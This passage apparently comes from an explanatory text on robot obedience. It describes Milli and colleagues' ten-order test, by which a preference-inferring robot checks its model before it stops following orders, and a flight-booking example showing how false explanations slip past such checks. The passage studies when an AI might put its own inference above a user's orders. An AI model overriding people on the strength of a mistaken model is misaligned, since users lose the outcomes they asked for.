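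Milli and colleagues turn this into a test for the maximum-likelihood robot. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether the weights inferred from that order alone would have led to the same action. If its list of features is complete, the actions should almost always match. If they differ too often, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, the robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

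The booking of flight C would pass such checks. The user with opposite tastes would choose C 67% of the time, so the assistant has a good explanation and no reason to doubt it. It can avoid this particular error by recording which flights had free seats when the user chose. A long list of features keeps a robot obedient, but it also makes false explanations easier to find, so the robot has a harder time noticing that its model is wrong. The ten-order test is also limited, because it can reveal a missing feature only if that feature affects one of the ten orders. If a user's first ten trips have no fixed arrival time, the assistant gets no sign that arrival times matter before the eleventh trip, which may be the one to the wedding.
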